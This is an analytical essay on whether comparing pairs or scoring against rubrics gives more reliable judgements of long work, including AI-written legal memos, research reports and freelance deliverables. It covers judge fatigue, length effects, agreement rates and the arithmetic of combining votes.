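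Both checks are harder to use with long work. A judge is likely to recognise a 20-page report and may remember the earlier verdict, which would make the judge look more consistent. Two identical reports are obvious from the first page. A more demanding check would use two nearly identical reports, one with a serious error deep in the text. If judges found such errors in the morning but missed them in the afternoon, that would be direct evidence that they were reading less thoroughly.

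### A day of 40-minute comparisons

Comparing two agentic outputs could take about 40 minutes, as long as comparing two 20-page reports, if the judge has to open files and run a program. At that rate, a judge completes nine pairs in six hours, not counting breaks.

The table compares this with faster work. The 7.5-minute figure is an assumption from an exam scenario in RM Compare's *comparative judgement a viable alternative to marking at scale*, and the 22-minute figure is the slowest tax-law examiner's median time. The last column is for forty pieces with 20 comparisons each, which is 400 comparisons in total because each comparison covers two pieces.

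| Material | Time per pair | Pairs in six hours | Judge-days for 400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short school essays | 30 seconds | 720 | 0.6 |
| GCSE literature scripts | 7.5 minutes | 48 | 8 |
| Tax-law exams | 22 minutes | 16 | 24 |
| Agentic output | 40 minutes | 9 | 44 |

Findings about fatigue after a given number of comparisons don't transfer between these rows. Sixty comparisons at 50 seconds each take 50 minutes, by which time a judge of agentic output has only just begun the second pair. So steady judging over dozens of short comparisons is evidence about the first hour of work, but little evidence about the sixth. With long pieces, attention can also fade within a single pair, so that the judge reads the second report less carefully than the first.

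Longer comparisons also make shortcuts more tempting. A teacher who spends 20 seconds on each pair of essays instead of the 30 needed saves about 17 minutes over 100 pairs, while a judge who spends five minutes on each agentic pair instead of the 40 needed saves more than five hours over nine pairs.

The type of work matters as well as its length. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* notes that studies of second-language writing have concentrated on relatively short texts. In Chartered College of Teaching's *Compare the marking*, teachers who had tried comparative judgement at a secondary school thought an analytical essay on *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* was too ambitious for a first task. They suspected that quick, accurate choices are easier when the question is how well something is written. This was one school's impression, but a research report or legal memo has more in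 common with the analytical essay than with a piece judged on how well it is written.

Slow comparisons also make fatigue harder to detect. If judges matched the final ranking in 80% of morning choices but only 70% of afternoon ones, an organiser would need about 290 choices from each half of the day for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. One teacher judging essays at 30 seconds a pair could make all 580 choices in under five hours. At nine pairs a day, the same number of choices would take about 64 judge-days, longer than the whole exercise of 400 comparisons.

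## Whether comparing beats scoring against a rubric

Comparing long pieces of work takes so much time that an organiser has to consider having judges score each piece separately against a rubric, which exam boards call a mark scheme. Advocates of comparative judgement say comparing is worth the time because people make better decisions when they see two pieces side by side. *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* contrasts this with a rival explanation, that the method works because it collects many quick decisions about every piece, while ordinary marking usually collects one.

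The two explanations lead to different advice. If the benefit comes from seeing the pieces side by side, a single expert should compare rather than score. But if it comes from the number of decisions, having several people score each piece should work just as well.

Published reliability figures can't show whether comparing beats scoring against a rubric. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* cites an overview of 16 comparative exercises with scale separation reliabilities (SSRs) from .73 to .99, higher than essay marking usually achieves. But the SSRs describe the combined decisions of a whole panel, while most marking figures describe one or two markers.

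### Comparisons rebuilt from marks

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, Benton and Gallacher held the number of decisions constant. They started with the random pairs of GCSE English essays that 16 examiners had judged in Vitello and Bramley's experiment. For an earlier study, 17 other examiners had each given all 150 essays a mark out of 40.

Benton and Gallacher used those marks to rebuild every comparison. If the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, they looked up the marks that the first marker gave those two essays and recorded a win for the essay with the higher mark. They settled ties at random. They then turned these pseudo-comparisons into scores with the same statistical method they used for the real ones, although nobody had chosen between two essays to produce them.

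To see which scores were better, they correlated each set with the students' results in supervised English Language coursework (128 students) and the whole English Literature GCSE (121 students).

| Method | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with Literature GCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons | 23.5 | .57 | .61 |
| Pseudo-comparisons | 94 | .56 | .65 |
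| One marker | 7 | .48 | .54 |
| One marker, scaled | 7 | .51 | .58 |
| Two markers | 14 | .56 | .62 |
| Two markers, scaled | 14 | .58 | .65 |
| Average of 17 markers | 119 | .66 | .74 |

The real comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the pseudo-comparisons did. Benton and Gallacher concluded that there is "nothing magical about placing two essays next to each other". They think comparison beats a single marker because it uses more decisions and better statistics. In the table, "scaled" means adjusted for each marker's average mark and spread of marks, which removes differences in severity. That adjustment alone closed a third to a half of the gap between one marker and real comparison.

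Comparing was also less efficient than marking, because it took about as long as having three examiners mark every essay but predicted only about as well as having two.

With so few students, differences of a few hundredths could be chance, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from comparing. The pseudo-comparisons also discard information, because a win by one mark counts the same as a win by fifteen. That helps explain why the plain average of 17 marks predicted so much better. An examiner's choice of winner was about as informative after 3.5 minutes comparing two essays as after 14 minutes marking both, but the marks also showed how far apart the essays were.

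The benefit from scaling marks is compatible with Ian Jones's finding, in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, that raw scores from comparisons usually do as well as modelled ones. Every judge awards exactly one win per pair, so a count of wins doesn't depend on how harsh or lenient the judges are. Marks gain more from scaling because they do depend on this.

### A simpler mark scheme

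If the number of decisions matters most, the best method is the one that produces the largest number of useful decisions per hour of judging. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) tested this on three sets of 150 GCSE essays with matching marks. Fifteen examiners compared pairs from one set and ranked packs of ten from another. Ten of them scored the third set with a cut-down mark scheme called levels-only.

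Under the full scheme, an examiner picks a level for each skill and then a precise mark within it. Levels-only marking drops the second step, so the examiner gives up to 6 for content and organisation and up to 4 for technical accuracy. It took 3.1 minutes per essay, compared with 8.9 for full marking and 3.7 for comparing a pair. The last column of the table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the marks for another essay by the same students.

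| Method | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scheme, one marker | 149 | not measured | .60–.64 |
| Levels-only, three markers | 157 | .84 | .71 |
| 6 comparisons per essay | 183 | .58 | .66 |
| Levels-only, five markers | 261 | .90 | .73 |
| 10 comparisons per essay | 304 | .75 | .71 |
| 18.7 comparisons per essay | 568 | .87 | .74 |

Three markers who assigned only levels did as well as ten comparisons per essay, in about half the time. The evidence for the time saving is firmer than the evidence for equal performance, because the two methods were applied to different essays, their reliability figures come from different formulas, and the differences in correlation between them were not statistically significant.

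Comparing essays did no worse than full marking when both took about the same time. In the set of essays used for comparison, one full mark correlated at .64 with the score on the other essay. Four comparisons per essay took slightly less time than one full mark and gave a correlation of .61, while six took slightly more and gave .66.

*Rank ordering versus marking* (Holmes, Black and Morin), a study by the English exam regulator Ofqual, tested marking, ranking and comparing on 60 answers to each of three history questions. All three methods put the answers in very similar orders, and examiners were no more consistent when ranking than when marking. *Comparative Judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking!* (Wheadon, 2018) is more favourable to comparing. It reports, from the same study, that comparing matched one marker after four judgements per script and two markers after five.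 Wheadon was writing for No More Marking, which has a commercial interest in the method. The figure of four fits the English essays fairly well. The figure of five looks optimistic, since 13 comparisons per essay predicted no better than two markers in Benton and Gallacher's data.

Learning to compare doesn't seem to make people better markers either. In *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019) trained ten history examiners in two ways, once with the usual mark scheme and once by ranking sample essays before marking them. The examiners marked more reliably after the usual training, except on the very best and worst essays, where ranking worked slightly better.

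### Fifty-one lawyers and three levels of quality

All these examiners were marking short essays with the kind of scheme they had used for years. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to judging long AI-written work, and comparing clearly beat scoring against a rubric.

The researchers built a standard of quality that did not depend on either method. They took 30 legal tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task was to draft questions for a first client interview, and another was to explain when a warrant agreement expires. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level they requested for six qualities, such as analytical depth, precision and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, so different lawyers mostly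 read different texts.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three against a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

| | Comparing | Rubric |
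|---|---|---|
| Judgements that put the higher level ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | .908 | .150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers combined all the judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels. The intended ranking scores 1, a ranking with two neighbouring levels swapped scores .5, and random rankings average 0. By this measure, the lawyers' comparisons were nearly perfect and their rubric scores were not much better than chance, although the two methods differed by only 13 percentage points on individual judgements.

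Combining votes accounts for most of that contrast. Each task has three pairs of levels, so the 30 tasks have 90, and 1,530 choices give each pair 17 votes on average. If every vote has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level and the votes are independent, the chance that at least 9 of the 17 do so is

P = Σ C(17, k) · 0.669ᵏ · 0.331¹⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 9 to 17, ≈ 0.93

The combined comparisons ordered the levels correctly in 97% of tasks for excellent against intermediate, 93% for good against intermediate and 83% for excellent against good. The average of 91% is close to the calculated figure. Starting from the rubrics' 54.2%, the same calculation gives only about 64%, and the averaged rubric scores gave the right order between 53% and 60% of the time.

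The assumption that votes are independent also fits the data well. Two independent votes should agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²), and Yang and colleagues found that two lawyers judging the same pair of levels agreed 55.3% of the time.

But these majorities rank levels of quality, not individual documents. Seventeen votes can show that one prompt tends to produce better memos than another. A law firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two memos still gets the intended answer only about two-thirds of the time. If it asked 17 lawyers to read the same two memos, the same passage might mislead them all, making the majority less reliable than the formula implies.

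### Why the rubrics did so badly

Benton and Gallacher's explanation doesn't apply to this result. About 17 lawyers judged each task under each method, so comparing didn't benefit from having more judges. Differences in the lawyers' severity can't explain the result either, because a harsh lawyer scored all three levels and lowered their scores alike. Either comparing improved the lawyers' decisions, or these rubrics were poor at detecting the differences the researchers had created.

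There is good evidence that the rubrics were at least part of the problem. They were checklists of 2 to 26 items that gave points for particular elements and deducted points for errors. When two outputs of different quality levels were compared on a single item, they earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. In the remaining quarter, the better output won only slightly more often than it lost. Excellent outputs beat intermediate ones on 14.1% of all item-by-item comparisons between them and lost on 10.5%.

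An intermediate memo can earn full points by mentioning every provision on the checklist, even if an excellent memo explains far better how the provisions interact. The researchers checked what 84 items from five rubrics were meant to assess, and 80% matched one of the six qualities they had varied, but most of those items concerned completeness. The lawyers' total scores were spread widely, so the rubrics were not simply too easy.

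The GCSE mark scheme, by contrast, describes levels of overall performance, and the examiner looks for the one that fits the essay. That may be why marks did about as well as comparisons in the 2018 study, while the legal rubric scores did much worse. *JudgmentBench* had no third group of lawyers who gave each output an overall mark out of ten, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparing and how much from dropping the checklist. Benton and Gallacher suggested trying such quick marks on essays.

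### How much was length?

Length may also have influenced the lawyers' choices. The excellent outputs were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so always picking the longer text would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly.

The lawyers can't have read both outputs in full in many of these pairs. In half the pairs, the longer output had at least 595 more words than the other. At 300 words a minute, those extra words alone take about two minutes to read, slightly longer than the lawyers spent on the median comparison.

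To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had lawyers rejudge pairs they had seen before, with the length difference reversed. They kept the excellent output and had the model write a new version of the weaker one at the same requested quality. For example, if the excellent output had 1,800 words and the weaker one 900, the new version had to have about 2,700. Twelve lawyers made 300 of these comparisons. They had preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time before the change, but only 43.7% of the time afterwards.

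The researchers split the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a part associated with everything else, Q:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Half the difference between the two rates gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points. About 66% of the original advantage over chance was therefore associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 44% to 94%.

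This model implies that lawyers would have preferred the excellent output 57% of the time if both outputs had been equally long. At that rate, a majority of 17 independent votes would favor the excellent output only about 72% of the time, and raising that to 93% would take about 110 votes.

Yang and colleagues caution that a preference associated with length is not necessarily a bias. Good legal work often needs space to cover exceptions and unusual cases. Asking for a longer version may also have led the model to add useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had reason to change their minds. The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. In the original comparisons, lawyers did not respond much to the size of the gap in word count, choosing the higher level 64.0% of the time when it was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

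Nobody rescored the lengthened outputs with the rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether comparing rewards length more than scoring does. The 2018 study did make that comparison for essays. Very short essays scored poorly, but essays of above-average length gained nothing from the extra words. The pattern was the same for comparisons, for the average of the 17 markers and for the Principal Examiner's marks. This is reassuring for 500-word essays, but it is weak evidence about reports that judges skim, because the examiners had time to read both essays in full and length was a much poorer guide to quality.

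The most experienced lawyers agreed least with the intended order. Those with up to seven years in practice preferred the higher level about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. Perhaps the senior lawyers were worse at this task, were less impressed by length, or wanted a shorter memo than the researchers considered excellent. The length test was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

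### AI judges

Eight AI judges evaluated the same legal work, and all of them put it in the intended order more often by comparing than by scoring against a rubric. For the lawyers and five of the AI judges, the table gives the share of judgements that put the higher level ahead.

| Judge | Comparing | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
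| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than chance because of the points it deducted for errors. Before deductions, better outputs scored higher, averaging 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 from the lowest level to the highest. But they also lost more points (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), so the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, with the excellent outputs last. Longer outputs probably gave the model more places to find fault. Without the deductions, the share of tasks in which it ranked excellent outputs above intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%.

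The high figures for comparing also warrant caution. Claude Opus 4.8's 89% could reflect legal judgement, a preference for longer answers, or both, because the researchers reversed the lengths only for human judges.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows how much the choice of scale can matter. It tests whether AI judges can recognise a response that uses a user's history appropriately. Each of its 403 pairs contains a correct response and a matching one with an error. Five AI judges chose correctly 89.0% of the time when comparing the two. When they scored each response from 1 to 5, the correct one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs. Nearly all the rest were ties, and the wrong response scored higher in only about 1% of pairs. Breaking ties at random would have raised the accuracy of scoring to 81%, so about two-thirds of the gap came from a scale too coarse to separate the responses.

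Sometimes a tie is the right answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored paired responses an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale. Forced to pick a winner, they often picked a different one when asked again. The judges in *PersEvalBench* kept their choice 90.5% of the time when the order of the two responses was swapped, so they were mostly detecting real differences. Repeating some comparisons in this way lets an organiser tell a small difference from a random choice.

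*MENLO* (2025) provides better evidence that comparing itself helps, because it used the same rubric throughout. AI judges graded how native-like responses sounded in 47 languages, sometimes seeing one response at a time and sometimes two side by side. Seeing two raised the accuracy of the preferences implied by their grades by up to 18%. Giving the judges worked examples helped less. The rubric was detailed, so the second response evidently gave the judges something the written criteria did not.

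Comparing can also make AI judges agree more about which systems are best. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores by AI judges and found that individual judges consistently favour particular systems. Testing the systems on more questions can't average out one judge's preferences, so the reliability of a single judge has a ceiling:

ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance in judges' preferences for particular systems)

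On MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions for chat models, the ceiling was .80 when six current models scored responses on a generic rubric. In a test with 11 systems, comparing responses raised it to .986. Better scoring also helped. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of .8 from 18 to 3. Comparisons were also affected by order, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. As with SSR, a preference shared by all the judges would also raise this reliability.

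### What the time saving is worth

Comparing two legal outputs took less than half as long as scoring one, but ranking a large set takes many more comparisons than scores. The table shows how many comparisons per piece a judge could make in the time needed to score that piece once, with each comparison's time split equally between the two pieces. The figures for science reports come from an earlier experiment cited in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*.

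| Work | One score | One comparison | Comparisons per piece in the time of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science reports | 51 seconds | 33 seconds | 3.1 |
| GCSE essays, full scheme | 8.9 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 4.9 |
| GCSE essays, levels-only | 3.1 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 1.7 |
| AI-written legal work | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 4.9 |

At the lawyers' speeds, scoring forty memos once takes just over three hours. Ranking them with 20 comparisons per memo takes nearly 13 hours, long enough to score every memo four times. Repeated scoring would probably have been a poor use of that time with the rubrics in *JudgmentBench*, but probably the better choice with a scheme as good as the levels-only one.

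Comparing saves even less time when judges read long work in full. A 20-page report takes about 20 minutes to read, whether the judge scores it or compares it with another. Unless the rubric takes long to fill in, twenty scores per report take about as long as twenty comparisons per report, and each score also records how good the judge thought the report was. Comparing is much faster only when judges spend most of their time deciding on a mark, or when comparing lets them skip some of the reading.

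### What rubrics still offer

A comparison leaves no record of why one piece lost, so its result is hard to explain to the people it affects. For *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, Walland (2022) interviewed the 15 examiners who had compared and ranked GCSE essays. One doubted that a parent would accept "well it was a gut feeling" as an explanation of a child's result. Another could sometimes decide after a paragraph or two and worried about going too fast. The same examiner also called it "liberating" to use professional judgement instead of an overly complex mark scheme. The examiners also liked that no result depended on one person.

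Using a rubric can also make faults in the scoring easier to find. GPT-5.4 had recorded points and deductions separately, so Yang and colleagues could trace its reversed ranking to the deductions and recalculate the scores without them. Measuring how much length had influenced the comparisons required new texts and 300 more judgements.

Comparisons have the advantage when nobody can list in advance everything that makes a piece good. A checklist written for a report on water mains may have no item for an unexpected but excellent suggestion, such as lining the old pipes instead of replacing them. Holmes and colleagues note that rubric marks can also bunch at the boundary between two levels when many answers lack one feature that the higher level requires. AI judges' scores bunch in a similar way in *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well models propose hypotheses. In scientific subjects,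 95% to 98% of the rubric scores were at least 4 out of 5. The paper therefore uses comparisons to rank the models and keeps the rubric scores for diagnosis.

A rubric doesn't guarantee that judges assess each criterion separately either. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* describes geography examiners who reconsidered their marks when the total didn't fit their overall impression of the work. A lawyer who likes a memo may likewise give it the benefit of the doubt on every item.

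Even so, a rubric can include a check that a judge would otherwise skip. For the reports on water mains, an item like "the main cost estimate matches the source it cites" requires the judge to find the figure and look it up. That takes a few minutes, and a judge in a hurry may still tick the box without looking, but the organiser can then verify that specific answer.

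## How far judges agree on long AI outputs

Exam researchers usually report the reliability of a finished ranking. AI developers more often report an agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two judges choose the same response. Equally good judges can produce a reliability of .9 and an agreement rate of 70%, because reliability describes scores that average many choices, while an agreement rate compares one choice by each of two people.

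The Bradley–Terry model connects the two figures. If two judges share one standard and differ only by chance, the earlier formula for a repeated choice, p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p), also gives the probability that they agree. The table applies this formula to random pairs, using the average values of p(1 − p) from the earlier table on the spread of quality.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Agreement rate on random pairs | Comparisons per piece for a reliability of .9 |
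|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 76% | 19 |
| 1.5 logits | 71% | 27 |
| 1 logit | 64% | 50 |
| 0.5 logits | 55% | 160 |

Judges who agree on only 71% of pairs can rank essays with a reliability of .9 if each essay appears in about 27 comparisons. In most preference data, each response appears in only one, so disagreements between judges can't be averaged out. The same judges would also agree less often on similar reports than on a year group's essays, which vary more, so a low agreement rate doesn't prove that the judges were careless.

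### 5,651 pairs of research reports

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, measured agreement on long reports at an unusually large scale. They had AI systems write several reports on each of thousands of research questions in Chinese and English. Human reviewers and an AI checker removed reports with obvious factual errors, messy citations or shallow reasoning, and kept the two best for each question. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, then judged each of the 5,651 pairs.

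The instructions told judges to read both reports in full, reread them side by side and choose the one that better met the need behind the question, with no ties allowed. The researchers encouraged judges to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and rejected choices made in under 3 minutes. At 300 words a minute, a judge can read 4,500 words once in 15 minutes, so anyone who spent no more than that on a pair with a higher combined word count must have skimmed.

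Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

When judges choose between two options and favour neither side overall, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or about .43. Lv and colleagues also report kappa by topic, and the last column converts those values back into agreement rates.

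| Topic | Kappa | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | .503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | .476 | 74% |
| Daily life | .371 | 69% |
| Arts | .348 | 67% |

Lv and colleagues say the differences arise because law and science are easier to verify, while arts and daily life are more subjective. That is plausible, but the law reports may also have differed more in quality. The gap is smaller than the kappas make it look, and even on law, two experts disagreed about one pair in four.

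The study's design lowered agreement in some ways and raised it in others. Keeping only the two best reports made the pairs close in quality, which lowers agreement. But the researchers admitted only judges who matched at least 80% of the researchers' verdicts on 20 practice pairs, retrained anyone who later fell below that level on hidden test pairs, and reviewed batches with a kappa under .4. These checks catch careless judges, but they also favour judges who share the researchers' taste.

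### What 71% agreement can mean

Suppose each pair has a more popular answer, and every judge independently picks it with the same probability p. An agreement rate of 71.4% then gives

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714, so p ≈ 0.83

The chance that a majority of three judges picks the popular answer is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

Real pairs are not equally difficult, however. The agreement rate would also be 71.4% if everyone agreed on 42.8% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 57.2%:

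0.428 × 1 + 0.572 × 0.5 = 0.714

In that case extra judges would be useless, because one judge is enough for an obvious pair and there is no majority preference to find for a coin-toss pair. A new panel of three relabelling every pair would reproduce about 85% of the majority labels if all pairs were equally hard, but only 71% if every pair were either obvious or a coin toss. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between.

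When three judges compare pairs of reports, the share of unanimous votes can't show how much the pairs vary in difficulty. If the judges must choose one report from each pair, they either all agree or split 2–1, and in a 2–1 split one of the three pairings of judges agrees. An agreement rate of 71.4% therefore means the vote is unanimous on about 57% of pairs, whatever the mix of difficulty. With a fourth judge, votes would split 2–2 on about 12% of pairs if all were equally hard, and on about 21% if each was either obvious or a coin toss. A few hundred pairs would be enough to tell these extremes apart.

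The difference matters for interpreting Lv and colleagues' results. They call 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and say that their best model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But 71.4% is how often one judge agrees with another, and they tested the model against the majority vote of three judges. If all pairs were equally hard, a model that always picked the response most judges prefer would match 92% of the majority labels. The upper bound falls to 71% only if judges disagree solely on pairs where each is equally likely to choose either response. The model could therefore have between 6 and 26 percentage points left to gain.

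None of this arithmetic shows that the popular answer is correct, since most judges may share the same error.

### An hour or more per comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave judges much more time. It is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and the 220 tasks in its public part take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. Judges from the relevant occupation received the original request and its reference files, and compared unlabelled work, including spreadsheets and slides, by AI models and a human professional. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time a judge graded a given task.

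Hiding who had made each piece did not fully work. For example, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Such clues could have influenced a judge with a view about AI.

Agreement between judges in GDPval averaged 70.8%, almost the same as for the research reports, but the two figures measure different things. GDPval scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. It calculated agreement between two judges as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so if one judge chose a winner and the other declared a tie, that counted as half an agreement. Because the tasks, judges and scoring rules all differed, the similar rates don't show that the extra hour was wasted.

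Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As models approach professional quality, agreement should therefore fall even if the judges are just as good.

Disagreements also vary in seriousness, which a pairwise choice doesn't record. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. The new experts most often judged it acceptable but weaker. They thought GPT-5's work was better in about 23% of ratings, and bad or catastrophic in about 29%.

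### Freelance projects and the effect of ties

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated videos and browser games. The median project had taken a human professional 11.5 hours. Trained workers and subject experts judged the results in a web viewer that opened dozens of file types, including 3D models and interactive websites. The researchers excluded work that the viewer couldn't show, such as back-end and desktop software, so their agreement figures don't cover code that a judge would have to install and run.

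To rank the agents, judges compared two AI deliverables with the human version alongside. They chose the one closer to acceptable, or the better one if both were acceptable, and could call them equal. The researchers asked them to take no more than 30 minutes, and they averaged 17.4. Two judges gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and opposite verdicts 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, one picked a winner and the other saw no difference, so the agreement rate depends heavily on how these cases are counted.

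| Counting rule | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Only identical verdicts agree | 56.9% |
| A win against a tie is half an agreement | 75.5% |
| Only opposite verdicts disagree | 94.1% |

GDPval's 70.8% uses the half-agreement rule, so the comparable figure is 75.5%. Lv and colleagues avoided this problem by forbidding ties, but that forces two judges who both consider a pair equal to choose at random, so they agree only half the time. An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how often judges chose a tie and how they counted ties.

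Judges also decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the human's. They had up to 20 minutes, averaged 11.4, and could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Agreement on this question was 94.4%, which sounds far better than the other rates. But at that time the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% would agree by chance

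0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95%

of the time. The 94.4% shows that judges agreed most of the work was unacceptable, and almost nothing about whether they could recognise acceptable work.

The researchers audited every deliverable that judges had passed, and two of them rejudged 50 random cases without finding any that judges had wrongly failed. With a sample that small, the true rate of wrongful failures could be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's pass rate.

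As agents improve, the pass/fail agreement rate becomes more informative because chance agreement falls. At a pass rate of 40%, chance agreement would be only 52%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from mid-2026, reported a best pass rate of 15.8%, which makes chance agreement about 73%. The accompanying leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still listed the 94.4% agreement rate from the launch. Mazeika and colleagues had expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

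### Other long answers

Experts don't necessarily agree more when they choose between reports in their own field. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to rank sets of three reports on computer science questions. The experts read each report before ranking it, could declare ties, and took 45 to 50 minutes per set. They agreed only 55% of the time. The paper also lists agreement figures from other benchmarks of long answers, which range from 68% to 84%. The number of systems varied from three to seven, and some benchmarks used real users' questions while others used synthetic ones, so the range doesn't show which judges were better.

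*Ideation Arena* (2026) had a much larger panel of 105 researchers, who compared research ideas written by language models. For the 3,888 pairs that at least two researchers judged, it reports 56.8% agreement on overall quality and a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of about .60. Both figures can be true only if the alpha calculation counted near misses as partial agreement. This suggests that most disagreements were between a win and a tie, as they were for the freelance projects.

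An AI judge can seem to agree with people more than people agree with each other if it is tested on easier pairs. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of research reports (86%), compared with 65.7% for Lv and colleagues' model. But Wu and colleagues deliberately included pairs with large gaps in quality, while Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, so the difference in agreement may be due more to the pairs than to the evaluators.

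### Ranking two models

Random disagreement makes the gap between two models look smaller but doesn't reverse it. Suppose model X writes the more popular response in 60% of pairs, and judges pick the popular response 83% of the time. X's expected win rate is then

0.60 × 0.83 + 0.40 × 0.17 ≈ 57%

X still comes out ahead, but its lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to about 6.5. When every pair is equally hard and ties are not allowed, kappa equals (2p − 1)², where p is the chance that a judge picks the popular response. Detecting a small lead then takes about 1/kappa times as many pairs as it would with judges who always picked the popular response. For a kappa of .43, that is 2.3 times as many, so X's lead would need about 230 pairs instead of 100 to be twice its standard error.

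This explains how a leaderboard can be stable when its judges often disagree. The ranking in *Ideation Arena* remained stable when the researchers varied the panel and the subject areas. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues only 66% of the time, but their pooled choices put the three quality levels in nearly the intended order. Hwang and colleagues compared an automated benchmark's scores with experts' preferences and found a rank correlation of .25 for individual reports, but between .40 and .70 for whole systems. They conclude that pairwise preferences are best suited to comparing systems. The system-level correlations are rough because the study covered only six systems.

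A correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct scores. For the mid-2026 update, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened freelance deliverables in real applications. It ranked the agents much as people did, with a rank correlation of .90. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. It kept these two new models in the same order but was far too lenient with both. The human scores are also too imprecise for small gaps to mean much. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only 5 of the 240 projects.

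### Choosing a particular output

When a firm has to choose between two particular reports, a judge's mistake can't average out over many comparisons. If all pairs are as hard as the average pair in Lv and colleagues' data, a firm that asks one judge has about a 17% chance of getting the less popular report. The risk falls to 8% with three judges and 4% with five. A larger panel makes no difference if the reports are so close that judges choose at random, but then it matters little which one the firm picks, unless one contains an error that the judges missed.

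At GDPval's speed, five judgements of one pair take more than five hours. The firm can save some of that time by asking two judges first and adding a third only if they disagree, as Mazeika and colleagues did when comparing AI deliverables. When ties are not allowed, this gives the same result as always asking three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At an agreement rate of 71.4%, this method takes 2.3 judgements per pair on average.

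When ranking a larger set of reports, comparing each report with several others is usually better than repeating the same pair. Each new comparison then also provides information about another report, and no score depends too heavily on comparisons with just one other.

### Training on pairs labelled once

A reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs, so random disagreement in single labels does little harm. It even helps, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses the share of dissenting labels to estimate the gap between two responses' scores. If 83% of judges prefer one response, its score should be about 1.6 logits higher.

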